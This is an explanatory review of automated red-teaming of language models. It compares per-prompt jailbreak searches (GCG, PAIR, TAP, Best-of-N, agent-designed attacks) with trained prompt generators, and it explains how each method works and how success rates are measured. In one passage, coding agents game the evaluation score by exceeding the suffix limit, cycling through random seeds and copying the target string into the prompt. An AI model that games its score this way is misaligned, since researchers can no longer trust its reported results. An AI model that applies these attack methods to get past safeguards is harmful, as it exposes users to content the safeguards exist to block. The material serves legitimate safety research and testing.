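# Automated red-teaming: trained prompt generators and per-prompt search

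## What it means to elicit a behaviour, and two ways of finding prompts

Automated red-teaming uses software to find inputs that make a language model behave in a specified unwanted way. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing from those probabilities one token at a time. Developers train their models to refuse some requests and avoid some errors, then want to know where the training fails. People can probe a model by hand, but their time is expensive, and since the early 2020s researchers have increasingly used other models to do this. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with computing power comparable to its largest reinforcement-learning runs. The company used the attacker's attacks to harden GPT-5.6.

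The tester wants to find out whether a model, called the target model, will show a particular behaviour. A procedure proposes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores whether the response shows the behaviour. The score then goes back to the procedure. Most automated methods run some version of this loop. They differ mainly in what they change after each score, which may be the prompt or the weights of a model that writes prompts.

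The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or a language model with instructions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define the judge as a function that takes a response and a prompt and returns 1 or 0, and they distinguish it from the criteria an ideal assessor would apply. Experiments record the judge's verdicts, but people use them to draw conclusions about the verdicts an ideal assessor would give.

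### An exact string or a written criterion

The behaviour can be an exact text, y, which the target must produce word for word. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call this string elicitation. A program can check for success by comparing two strings. The target also assigns y some probability under any prompt, found by multiplying the probabilities of y's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A prompt that gives y one chance in a billion is useless in practice, but it is better than one that gives y one chance in a trillion. A tester who can read these probabilities can therefore tell which prompts are closer to working, well before any of them succeeds.

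Most behaviours of interest can be worded in many ways. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) includes the harmless goal of making the target urge daily exercise, which many different responses would do. The tester therefore writes a criterion, in this case a question asking whether the text urges daily exercise, and gives it to a judge model with the response. The score is the probability the judge assigns to "yes". Li and colleagues use a rubric, which pairs a question with the answer the tester hopes to get. In one of their tasks, the target had to support a common misconception, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls.

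A criterion can be narrow, like the one about exercise, or cover a whole class of responses. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue for broad criteria in *Jailbreak-Zero*. They say that a fixed list of forbidden examples goes out of date and misses risks, and that a developer can train a target to refuse only the items on the list. They instead use 14 written policies, each defining a category of unsafe content.

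In practice the two kinds mix, because strings are easier to optimise. For requests that a target ought to refuse, Li and colleagues followed earlier work and aimed at a string, the opening words of a compliant reply. A target can open obligingly and then say nothing harmful, so they added a judge's verdict to the training score. For rubrics they split the job between two models, one writing a response that would satisfy the rubric and the other writing a prompt for that response. When they trained a single model to go straight from rubric to prompt, the judge's average score stayed at −1.13, where imitation training alone had left it. The two-model version reached −0.70. (The scores are log-probabilities, so nearer to zero is better.)

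### Searching for one prompt, or learning to write many

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the target responds with y to the prompt x. Per-prompt search takes one behaviour y and looks for

x* = argmax over x of p(y|x),

the prompt under which y is most probable. It cannot try everything: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 possible prompts of twenty tokens. So a search starts from some prompt and improves it step by step. For the next behaviour it starts afresh.

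A generator is a model that learns to write eliciting prompts. Li and colleagues condition theirs on a behaviour y, meaning that they give it y as input, and train it to represent a distribution p(x|y) over prompts x for any y. Training maximises the average of log p(y|x), where y comes from a large pool of behaviours and x from the generator itself. This approach is called amortisation because the computationally intensive optimisation happens once, during training, and each later prompt takes only the time needed to write it. The tester can also draw as many prompts as they like from the distribution, which Li and colleagues compare to sampling from a Bayesian posterior.

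The same paper uses the string "over the lazy dog" as an example. One way to elicit it is to ask the target to repeat those words. Another is to supply the start of the well-known sentence about the quick brown fox and let the target finish it. These are two strategies because they work on the target in different ways, whereas a polite and a curt request for repetition differ only in wording. A search that maximises p(y|x) returns whichever prompt scores higher, though a tester may find another by running the search again from a different start. A generator could produce both, depending on how it was trained, but some of Li and colleagues' training runs ended with generators that asked for repetition most of the time.

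### How a generator learns

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good outputs by adjusting its weights to make those outputs more probable for the given inputs. To train a prompt generator this way, each example needs a response as the input and the prompt that produced it as the output. Such examples are easy to collect. Li and colleagues fed ordinary text to the target model, recorded how it continued, and trained the generator to predict the text from the continuation. After training on a million such pairs, the generator wrote prompts on the right subject, but they did not make the wanted response very probable.

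Reinforcement learning needs scores instead of examples. The model writes an output and receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model usually gets one reward for a whole piece of text. Here that text is an eliciting prompt, and the reward comes from the judge. In *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), the reward is the judge's average score over the responses the target might give, so a prompt that works fully one time in three, and otherwise not at all, gets a third of the maximum reward.

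*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, with one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. The updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Li and colleagues applied DPO by sampling several prompts for each string and, in each comparison, preferring the prompt that gave the string the higher probability.

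Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each output relative to others sampled for the same input. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It therefore doesn't need a critic, a second network that estimates how good an output should be. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the critic is typically as large as the model in training. Suppose a generator writes eight prompts for one behaviour and two succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two successes receive about +1.7 each and the six failures about −0.6. If all eight fail, every value is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the model learns nothing from the rewards. This matters a good deal when the behaviour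 is rare.

Trainers add further terms to the objective to keep the generator's prompts varied and readable. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads, as the average of −log p(x|y) over the generator's own prompts. A generator that always writes the same prompt has entropy zero, and one that divides its output evenly between two prompts has log 2, about 0.69. Adding entropy to the objective therefore rewards variety. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) lowers the objective as the generator drifts from the reference model it started from. A larger weight β on the penalty keeps the generator closer to that model but leaves it less room to increase its reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty a model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

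The KL penalty already contains an entropy term. It equals the cross-entropy against the reference model, which is high for text the reference finds improbable, minus the generator's own entropy. A single β thus buys fluency and spread in a fixed ratio. Li and colleagues wanted to set the two separately, so they maximise

elicitation reward + β₁ × entropy − β₂ × cross-entropy,

and setting β₁ above β₂ puts extra weight on variety.

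### What the tester can see of the target

With white-box access, the tester has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the probability of y. With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and see what comes back, though the boundary between the two is loose. Wallace and colleagues describe their attacker's access as black-box, with a limited number of queries, although the attacker often receives the log-probabilities of the target's tokens as well. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot may see only text and must then estimate p(y|x) by sampling responses and counting how often y appears, which is infeasible when the probability is one in a billion.

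The choice of method depends partly on the tester's access to the target model. Wallace and colleagues note that methods that optimise prompts token by token often need white-box access or a great many queries, and that their results transfer poorly to new models. They still regard these methods as complementary to their own. Testers can also try prompts on a substitute model first. Hu and colleagues run each prompt on a small open model, sample five responses, and keep the prompt only if the judge marks all five as unsafe. They report that the prompts they keep also work on the intended target in most cases.

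### Counting successes

As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed, so it depends on how many attempts each goal received. ASR@1 allows one attempt per behaviour, while ASR@k counts a behaviour as elicited if at least one of k prompts succeeds. Li and colleagues report ASR@25 for their misconception task, and the figure for GPT-Red is likewise the share of scenarios with at least one success.

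The chance of finding a success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each prompt succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. For k prompts that each succeed with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and GCG, a white-box search that uses gradients, scored 31%. The first method had 392 sampled responses per request in which to find a success, while GCG had only one.

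The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true when prompts are repeated. Suppose 10% of the prompts a generator might write always work and the rest never do. If the generator writes one prompt and uses it 25 times, its chance of success is still 10%. If it writes five different prompts and uses each five times, the chance is 41%. Near-copies are probably not much better than exact copies, since a target that resists one wording of a strategy will often resist another. ASR@25 therefore partly measures how diverse the generator's prompts are.

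Repeating a prompt does raise the chance of at least one success when the target's responses vary. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, fifty times each, at a setting that makes responses highly random. The judge recorded at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 purpose-built attack methods scored 88% on the same model. An ASR@50 therefore means little without a comparison to resampling the unaltered requests.

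Averages over behaviours can also mislead because they hide how much success rates vary between behaviours. An ASR@1 of 10% could mean that each behaviour is elicited on one attempt in ten, so that 25 independent attempts would raise the success rate to 93%. It could also mean that a tenth of the behaviours are always elicited and the rest never are, so that the rate would stay at 10%. Real data lie between these extremes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts for any single harmful request, but the average over requests typically improves much more slowly because a few requests are very resistant. The ranking of methods can also reverse as attempts increase. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under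 Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report experiments on GPT-4.1-mini in which a method that was behind at one attempt had overtaken its rival by fifteen attempts.

Then there is the judge. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show, a judge will on average report

(true-positive rate) × α + (false-positive rate) × (1 − α).

In their example, two targets each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the mix of false positives and false negatives differs. The problem is worse for rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in one in a thousand responses, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of the other responses records about ten false successes for every real one.

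### Where the approaches part

Per-prompt search needs no training run and puts all its computation into the behaviour being tested. A conditioned generator must be trained first, but its proponents expect it to then produce varied prompts with little computation, including prompts for held-out behaviours, which it never trained on. In a third approach, the tester lists attack types and topics in advance and the search tries to find prompts for every combination, so the variety comes from the list. Beutel and colleagues write that one such method, from 2024, finds diverse attacks but needs more curation of what counts as diverse.

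Researchers disagree about whether a generator still writes varied prompts after training has rewarded the few kinds that work best, and whether it can elicit behaviours so rare that it almost never succeeds during training. They also disagree about how many prompts a tester must need for training to be worthwhile, and which prompts are most useful to a developer who wants to harden a model or estimate its risk. The two approaches can be combined. GPT-Red is a trained attacker that also searches, by querying its target repeatedly while composing each attack.

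## The case for searching for each prompt separately

Someone who wants a forbidden response from a chatbot doesn't send it a representative sample of prompts. They try things until one works, and then they can reuse it or post it online. This is the main argument for per-prompt search. For a behaviour y and the set X of prompts that a person could send, the number that matters is the worst case,

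max over x in X of p(y|x),

and the average of p(y|x) over prompts can be a poor guide to it. If one prompt in a million always elicits the behaviour and the rest never do, the average is one in a million and the worst case is 1. Per-prompt search aims at the maximum directly.

A search can only establish a lower bound on the worst case. If it finds a prompt that elicits the behaviour 40% of the time, the maximum rate is at least 40%, but a search that finds nothing proves very little, because a better one might have succeeded. Testers therefore want strong attacks tailored to the defence they are testing. *Claudini* (2026), a study of coding agents that improve attack algorithms, says that research on adversarial attacks has converged on this principle, and that fixed test sets systematically overstate how well defences work.

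Per-prompt search also has practical advantages. A tester can devote the whole search budget to the one behaviour that worries them. The search runs against the current target, whereas a trained generator may have learnt to exploit weaknesses that the developer has since fixed. A tester with a new target can also start immediately, using an off-the-shelf model to write prompts or no second model at all.

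### Three kinds of search

The methods that set the pattern date from 2023 and 2024, and their success rates belong to the models of those years. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which replaces tokens in a prompt under the guidance of gradients. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, had a language model rewrite the prompt after reading the target's reply. They called this PAIR, and Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned it into a branching search, TAP. The simplest method came last: Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent random variations of a request until one succeeded. (A jailbreak is an input that gets round a model's safety training.)

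| Method | Objective | Access | Budget per behaviour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Make a chosen opening of the response as probable as possible | White-box | 500 steps with 512 candidates each, about 256,000 evaluations | The request plus 20 tokens, usually meaningless |
| PAIR | A response that the judge accepts | Black-box | At most 90 queries | A readable prompt |
| TAP | A response that the judge accepts | Black-box | Ten rounds of at most 40 queries | A readable prompt |
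| Best-of-N | A response that the judge accepts | Black-box | Up to 10,000 queries | The request with random changes to its characters |

GCG leaves the request as it is and optimises a suffix, a short run of extra tokens. Its loss is −log p(y|x), where y is usually the opening of a compliant reply. Zou and colleagues preferred an opening to a complete harmful text because a complete text is only one of many responses that would count, and it fits only one request. With a twenty-token suffix and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are two million ways to change a single token, too many to test at every step. The gradient of the loss gives a rough estimate of how much each change would help. GCG uses it to shortlist 256 tokens for each position, picks 512 of the resulting 5,120 substitutions at random, computes the true loss for each and uses the best one to form the suffix for the next step.

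An earlier method, AutoPrompt, did almost the same but chose one position in advance at each step, which made it much less effective. Given the same number of evaluations, GCG made the open model Vicuna-7B produce 88% of a set of harmful strings word for word, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

PAIR needs no gradients. An attacker model writes a prompt from a description of the goal. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, the response and the judge's score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. Chao and colleagues ran thirty of these conversations in parallel, each lasting at most three rounds. A successful attack on Vicuna-13B took an average of 34 seconds and cost about three cents, while GCG with its default settings took nearly two hours on a data-centre GPU.

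TAP keeps several prompts at once, and *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) formally describes it as a form of beam search. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the goal before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and the ten best prompts go into the next round. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% of 50 harmful requests with an average of 16 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 78% with an average of 40.

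White-box access may still allow attacks to succeed where rewriting the prompt fails. In Mehrotra and colleagues' comparison, TAP succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and GCG on 54%. However, they took the GCG figure from Chao and colleagues, who report 2% for the same model in their revised paper, using a different set of requests and a different judge. The GCG results vary too much to support a firm conclusion.

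Best-of-N does not use failed attempts to guide later ones. With 10,000 variations per request, Hughes and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending the unaltered request once worked on Sonnet 0.6% of the time. Because repetition alone raises the success rate, they also sent each unaltered request 500 times. The variations achieved 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of this repetition on the three models for which they give figures.

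With this method, a prompt that usually fails can count as a success because of one lucky sample. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time. A typical success therefore establishes a lower bound of about 0.2 on the worst-case probability of a harmful response.

Testers who have stored their results can calculate what a smaller budget would have achieved. If k of M stored attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N attempts contains at least one success is

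1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With two successes in 100 attempts, ten attempts would have contained a success 19% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which gives this formula, warns that it describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts really differ, through randomness in the prompt, the target or its defences.

Extrapolating to a larger budget is harder. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve −log(ASR) = aN^(−b) to the first 1,000 attempts, estimating a and b for each model. They then predicted the ASR at 10,000 attempts or somewhat fewer, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. It also argues that the limited size of the datasets explains a reported switch to faster, exponential growth at large N. On this evidence, forecasting one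 order of magnitude ahead seems reasonable, but forecasting several orders ahead would depend on the form of the curve, which researchers disagree about.

### How much a search gains from the replies

PAIR's results give only modest support to the claim, made by supporters of search, that it adapts to the target. Chao and colleagues found that most successes came at the first or second query of a conversation, with diminishing returns after that. Results got worse beyond fifty rounds because the attacker fell into a loop. They settled on many short conversations, which is closer to sampling than to refinement.

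TAP does better because it compares variations and drops the weak ones. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 Turbo by letting the attacker write only one variation per round. They ran that version forty times for each request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. It reached 48%, against 84% for the full method. Removing the filter for off-topic prompts from the full method lowered success to 72% and raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 55.4. Restarting a weak search many times therefore worked less well than choosing between variations during the search, at least on these 50 requests.

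Evidence from recent models favours adaptation more clearly. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Both models resisted most attempts. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive and iterative, while fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working. A developer who tested only with the fixed disguises would have greatly overestimated the models' resistance to attack.

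Attacker models have also become better at planning. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) only written instructions and a goal. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 harmful requests. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin harmlessly and lead up to the request.

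The headline success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of 70 requests, but this counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced the highest harm score. The results for individual targets are more informative. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of requests with DeepSeek-V3, 61% with GPT-4o and 2.86% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The attackers varied nearly as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests, and Qwen3 235B on 13%, partly because Qwen3 tended to reveal its tactics to the target and sometimes stopped acting as the attacker.

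Two controls suggest that the conversation and the reasoning both mattered. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, every target's average harm score was under 0.6 on a scale that goes up to 5. When they used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker on a subset of requests, four of 900 responses (0.4%) reached the top score. With the reasoning models, the share ranged from 2.3% to 7.9% depending on the subject. The gap is large, but one non-reasoning attacker is limited evidence for a general claim about reasoning.

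They also tried a defence that added a fixed reminder after every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if anything so far had sought harmful content. With the reminder in place and DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, five of 900 messages led to the top score. This result is encouraging but incomplete, because under the worst-case argument a proper test would also redesign the attacker's instructions to get round the reminder.

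AI companies now run searches like this on their own models. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anthropic's Anvil as a system in which Claude autonomously searches for jailbreaks in the company's models and designs better safeguards. In a test for leaks of a model's reasoning, Anvil made its first substantial finding after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

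### Agents that improve the search itself

In the *Claudini* experiments, a language model writes the search algorithm that generates the attacks. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most runs, starts with 33 published GCG-type methods, their results, and a script that runs any method under a fixed compute budget. It reads the results, programs a new variant, submits it for evaluation, checks the outcome, and repeats. Nobody intervenes unless the agent gets stuck or starts to game the score. The score is the GCG loss, −log p(y|x), averaged over several strings or taken on a single request.

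The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attack had to find thirty tokens that would make the model classify a harmful request as safe. The researchers optimised every method on one request and evaluated it on 40 others. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of those 40, and the best methods from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. The agents gained mainly by overfitting less. The published method had a lower loss than the agents' best method on the request used for optimisation (0.02 against 0.13), but a higher loss on the other 40 (0.91 against 0.23).

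In the second experiment, the agents never saw the eventual target. They developed their methods on three small open models, where the string to elicit was ten random tokens and so had no meaning to exploit. The researchers then tested the methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model is supposed to treat as data. The attack had to make the model print one fixed word instead of answering the user's question. The best agent-designed methods succeeded on all 50 test questions. The best older method succeeded on 82%, even after a standard automatic tuning program ran 100 trials to improve its settings.

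These results support the claim that a failed search is weak evidence that a model is robust. Before the agents' work, someone could have tried every published method on the safeguard model and reported that it resisted attack in more than half of cases. Afterwards, the same model resisted in only a fifth. *Claudini* concludes that a new defence should at least survive this kind of automated attack before anyone accepts claims about its robustness. However, the methods all need gradients, so only a model's developer or the user of an open model can apply them directly.

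The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. In a repeat of the experiment, they received only GCG instead of the full library, though they could still use the internet. Opus 4.6's best training loss was then 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library, and GPT-5.5's was 6.03, compared with 1.06. Most of the progress with the library came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas mostly concerned local optima, where no single substitution improves the prompt but a quite different prompt would be better. For example, one variant replaces some tokens at random when a run stops improving, then continues.

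Some of the agents' apparent progress was spurious. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to exceed the permitted suffix length and to try one random seed after another, which lowered the training loss but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found that the prompt was longer than the string it had to elicit, so the prompt could include the string itself. This is a legitimate way to elicit a string, and is close to the requests for repetition that Li and colleagues' generators settled on, but it does not help to build a better optimiser, and the researchers excluded it.

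### Unreadable prompts and familiar routes

Token-level search often produces text that no person would write. A filter can detect such text by its high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns it a low probability. When Chao and colleagues put such a filter in front of Vicuna, GCG's attack success rate fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. Unreadable prompts also tend to work only on the model they were optimised against. Mehrotra and colleagues found that none of 50 GCG prompts that had succeeded on Vicuna worked on GPT-4o, whereas 20 of 49 TAP prompts did. Zou and colleagues got much better transfer by optimising one suffix against several models at once, but transfer declined if the search ran too long.

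The filter result is weaker than it looks. Chao and colleagues collected their prompts from an undefended model and applied the filter afterwards, so GCG had no chance to adapt to it. A search that knew about the filter could minimise

−log p(y|x) − λ log q(x),

where q(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model gives the prompt, and λ sets how much fluency counts. Li and colleagues' generator has a similar term in its objective. PAIR and TAP get fluency for nothing, because a language model writes their prompts.

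Whether unreadable prompts are a defect depends on the tester's choice of X. An attacker can paste in any string, so a developer worried about attackers should include them in X. A developer who wants to know what ordinary users might run into should restrict X to prompts people could plausibly write, in which case they learn almost nothing from a GCG suffix.

A more serious difficulty is that each of these methods normally stops when it succeeds, so a success reveals little about other prompts that produce the same output. For example, a search for "over the lazy dog" might return a request to repeat the phrase. If the developer then trains the target to refuse such requests, the prompt about the fox still works, and the search did not reveal it.

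The tester can run the search again, but the new run may well produce similar attacks. PAIR's thirty conversations use three different starting instructions. When Chao and colleagues tried these separately on Vicuna, the role-play instruction found 82 of the 88 successes by itself. The reasoning models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study also invented little, and mostly used the kinds of persuasion listed in their instructions. There is some evidence against this. Zou and colleagues' best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, but at least one of their suffixes worked on 46.9%, so the suffixes did not all fail on the same requests. That doesn't show that they worked in different ways, which would be hard to establish for meaningless strings.

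In the original GCG paper, one suffix optimised for many requests outperformed separate searches on Llama 2 7B Chat, a counterexample to the idea that each behaviour deserves its own search. Separate searches succeeded for 56% of harmful requests. A single suffix optimised over 25 requests together succeeded on 88% of those, and on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. Perhaps optimising for many requests at once kept the suffix from overfitting to one of them. The older methods overfitted in a similar way in the *Claudini* experiments.

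Some search methods vary their starting points to avoid finding the same routes repeatedly. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), an attacker model works through strategies proposed by people and refines each based on its failures. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* extends TAP by giving the attacker several identities. *AB jailbreaking* combines two of the families. A language model writes several versions of each harmful request, a judge filters them, and a suffix search starts from each remaining version. On five open models of about seven billion parameters, at least one version succeeded for 93% of behaviours on average, but only 55.7% of the versions succeeded, so a tester who tried just one version of each request would have missed many of the successes.

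Varied starting points help, but their source can limit how varied they are. If people write the list of strategies, the search can miss whatever they didn't think of, and the method begins to resemble a search over a fixed grid of attack types. If a language model writes the starting points without being trained for the task, they will probably reflect the approaches it already tends to produce.

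## The case for training a generator conditioned on the behaviour

Variety can also come from the training objective, which Li and colleagues rely on for their behaviour-conditioned generator, which they call an investigator. Perez and colleagues had already trained a prompt generator with reinforcement learning in 2022, but it was trained to elicit harmful responses in general.

Besides saving computation, a generator conditioned on the behaviour can help a developer who finds an alarming response in a log work out what the user probably sent. That need not be the prompt that makes the response most likely, because a less effective prompt may be the more probable source if users send it much more often. Bayes' rule correctly weighs a prompt's effectiveness against its rarity, and Li and colleagues chose an objective under which an ideal generator would follow it.

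### The distribution that training aims for

Fix a behaviour y and write q(x) for the probability that the generator responds to y with the prompt x. Write p(x) for the probability that the target model assigns to x as a piece of text. In this notation, the training objective is

E[log p(y|x)] + β₁ H(q) − β₂ H(q, p),

where the average runs over prompts from the generator, H(q) = E[−log q(x)] is the entropy, and H(q, p) = E[−log p(x)] is the cross-entropy.

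If β₁ and β₂ have the same value β, the three terms combine into

E[log p(y|x) + β log p(x) − β log q(x)] = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p\*),

with

p\*(x) = p(x) · p(y|x)^(1/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities p\*(x) add up to 1. The generator does not affect Z, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best possible generator is p\* itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derived the same form for rewards in general in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They treat the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

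At β = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, so p\*(x) is the posterior p(x|y), the probability that the prompt was x given that the response was y. As β shrinks, the exponent 1/β grows and magnifies small differences in effectiveness. In the limit, the generator produces only the most effective prompt, as a perfect per-prompt search would.

Suppose, for example, that only three prompts exist and the string to elicit is again "over the lazy dog". A request to repeat the words has a prior of 0.02 and elicits the string with probability 0.9. The start of the sentence about the fox has a prior of 0.06 and elicits it with probability 0.5. A question about the weather has a prior of 0.92 and elicits it with probability 0.0001. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.018, 0.03 and 0.000092, and dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.37, 0.62 and 0.002.

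| | Request to repeat | Start of the sentence | Weather question | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 20% |
| β = 1 (posterior) | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.002 | 65% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 | below 0.0001 | 71% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 90% |
| Search for the highest likelihood | 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

A search returns only the request for repetition. A generator that samples from the posterior succeeds less often on each attempt, but ten of its prompts would include both strategies about 99% of the time. It writes the start of the sentence more often than the request because, in this example, that prompt is three times as common and elicits the string more than half as often.

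### Training backwards from responses

Li and colleagues started with reverse training, the supervised stage in which the generator learns to predict prompts from the target's responses. For most of the jailbreak experiments, they took the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept opening messages between 128 and 1,024 characters long and removed near-duplicates, because a few users had sent many similar messages. This left 110,163 prompt-response pairs.

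In principle, reverse training could be enough. If the prompts come from p(x) and the responses from p(y|x), a model that fits the pairs perfectly has learnt the posterior, p(x|y). Li and colleagues pick the target's most probable token at each step instead of sampling, so a model trained on their pairs would not match this posterior exactly. Reverse training also encourages breadth, because the loss is high whenever the generator gives a low probability to a prompt in the data.

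However, the generator learns only from responses that occur in the data, and the responses that worry developers are rare there. In one test, the generator had to find prompts that would elicit 574 harmful sentences word for word. After reverse training alone, it succeeded for 2.6% of them.

Li and colleagues then train the generator with DPO on pairs of its own prompts. After each iteration, they sample new prompts from the improved generator and repeat, for up to 15 iterations in the jailbreaking experiments. This raised success on the 574 sentences to 98.8%.

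Repeating DPO also has a drawback, which the formula for p\* helps to explain. In the published algorithm, each iteration uses the current generator as its reference copy, not the original one. If every iteration reached its ideal optimum, n iterations would multiply the starting distribution by p(y|x)^(n/β), so 15 iterations would have the same effect as dividing β by 15. In the example with three prompts, a generator trained this way with β = 1 would produce the repetition prompt more than 99.9% of the time. DPO only approximates the optimum, but entropy also fell in the experiments, and after too many iterations the success rate dropped sharply and the generator began to produce gibberish.

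### Rounds that penalise earlier finds

When β₁ and β₂ differ, the ideal distribution is proportional to

p(x)^(β₂/β₁) · p(y|x)^(1/β₁).

DPO has a single β, so it cannot directly give variety the extra weight that Li and colleagues wanted. They instead use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 optimisation method that replaces a difficult part of an objective with a linear approximation, solves the simpler problem, moves part of the way towards the solution, and repeats with a new approximation. In their objective, the difficult part is the extra entropy, which has weight λ = β₁ − β₂. Its linear approximation is a penalty on prompts that the generator already favours.

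Each round therefore trains a new generator with DPO, starting again from the reverse-trained model, on the reward

log p(y|x) − λ log q̄(x|y),

where q̄ is the average of the generators from all earlier rounds. The first round has no earlier generators to average and is ordinary DPO. The final product is a mixture, in which each prompt comes from one of the round generators chosen at random.

Suppose the first round produced a generator that writes a request for repetition 99.9% of the time and the start of the sentence about the fox 0.1% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the reward for the request stays at about −0.1, while the reward for the start of the sentence rises from −0.7 to 2.8, so the second round will train the generator to write it. But the bonus depends only on novelty. If the first generator gave the weather question a probability of one in a billion, the question's reward is now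 1.2. That is lower than 2.8 but well above the reward for the request for repetition, which works nine times in ten. A large λ can therefore push later rounds towards prompts that are new but rarely work.

Something like this happened in a test on ordinary web text. The second-round generator was worse at eliciting the wanted strings than the reverse-trained model it had started from, but later rounds recovered. Most of the gain came within about the first four of nine rounds. Li and colleagues also found that a fully trained DPO generator could be too narrow to serve as a useful penalty. In the jailbreaking experiments, they instead penalised the prompts the generator produced after the second of its 15 iterations, when it used similar strategies with more varied wording.

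### From a written criterion to a prompt

For written criteria, a second model first writes a response that satisfies the criterion, and the prompt generator then writes a prompt to elicit that response. To train this response model, Li and colleagues collected responses from the target, had GPT-4o mini write a question about each, and had the judge answer it. They trained the model to predict the response from the question and answer, then refined it with DPO and Frank-Wolfe rounds. The reward was the log of the probability that the judge gives the wanted answer.

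There is a good reason to split the problem. If the judge sees only the response, then

p(x | criterion) = Σ p(x|y) · p(y | criterion),

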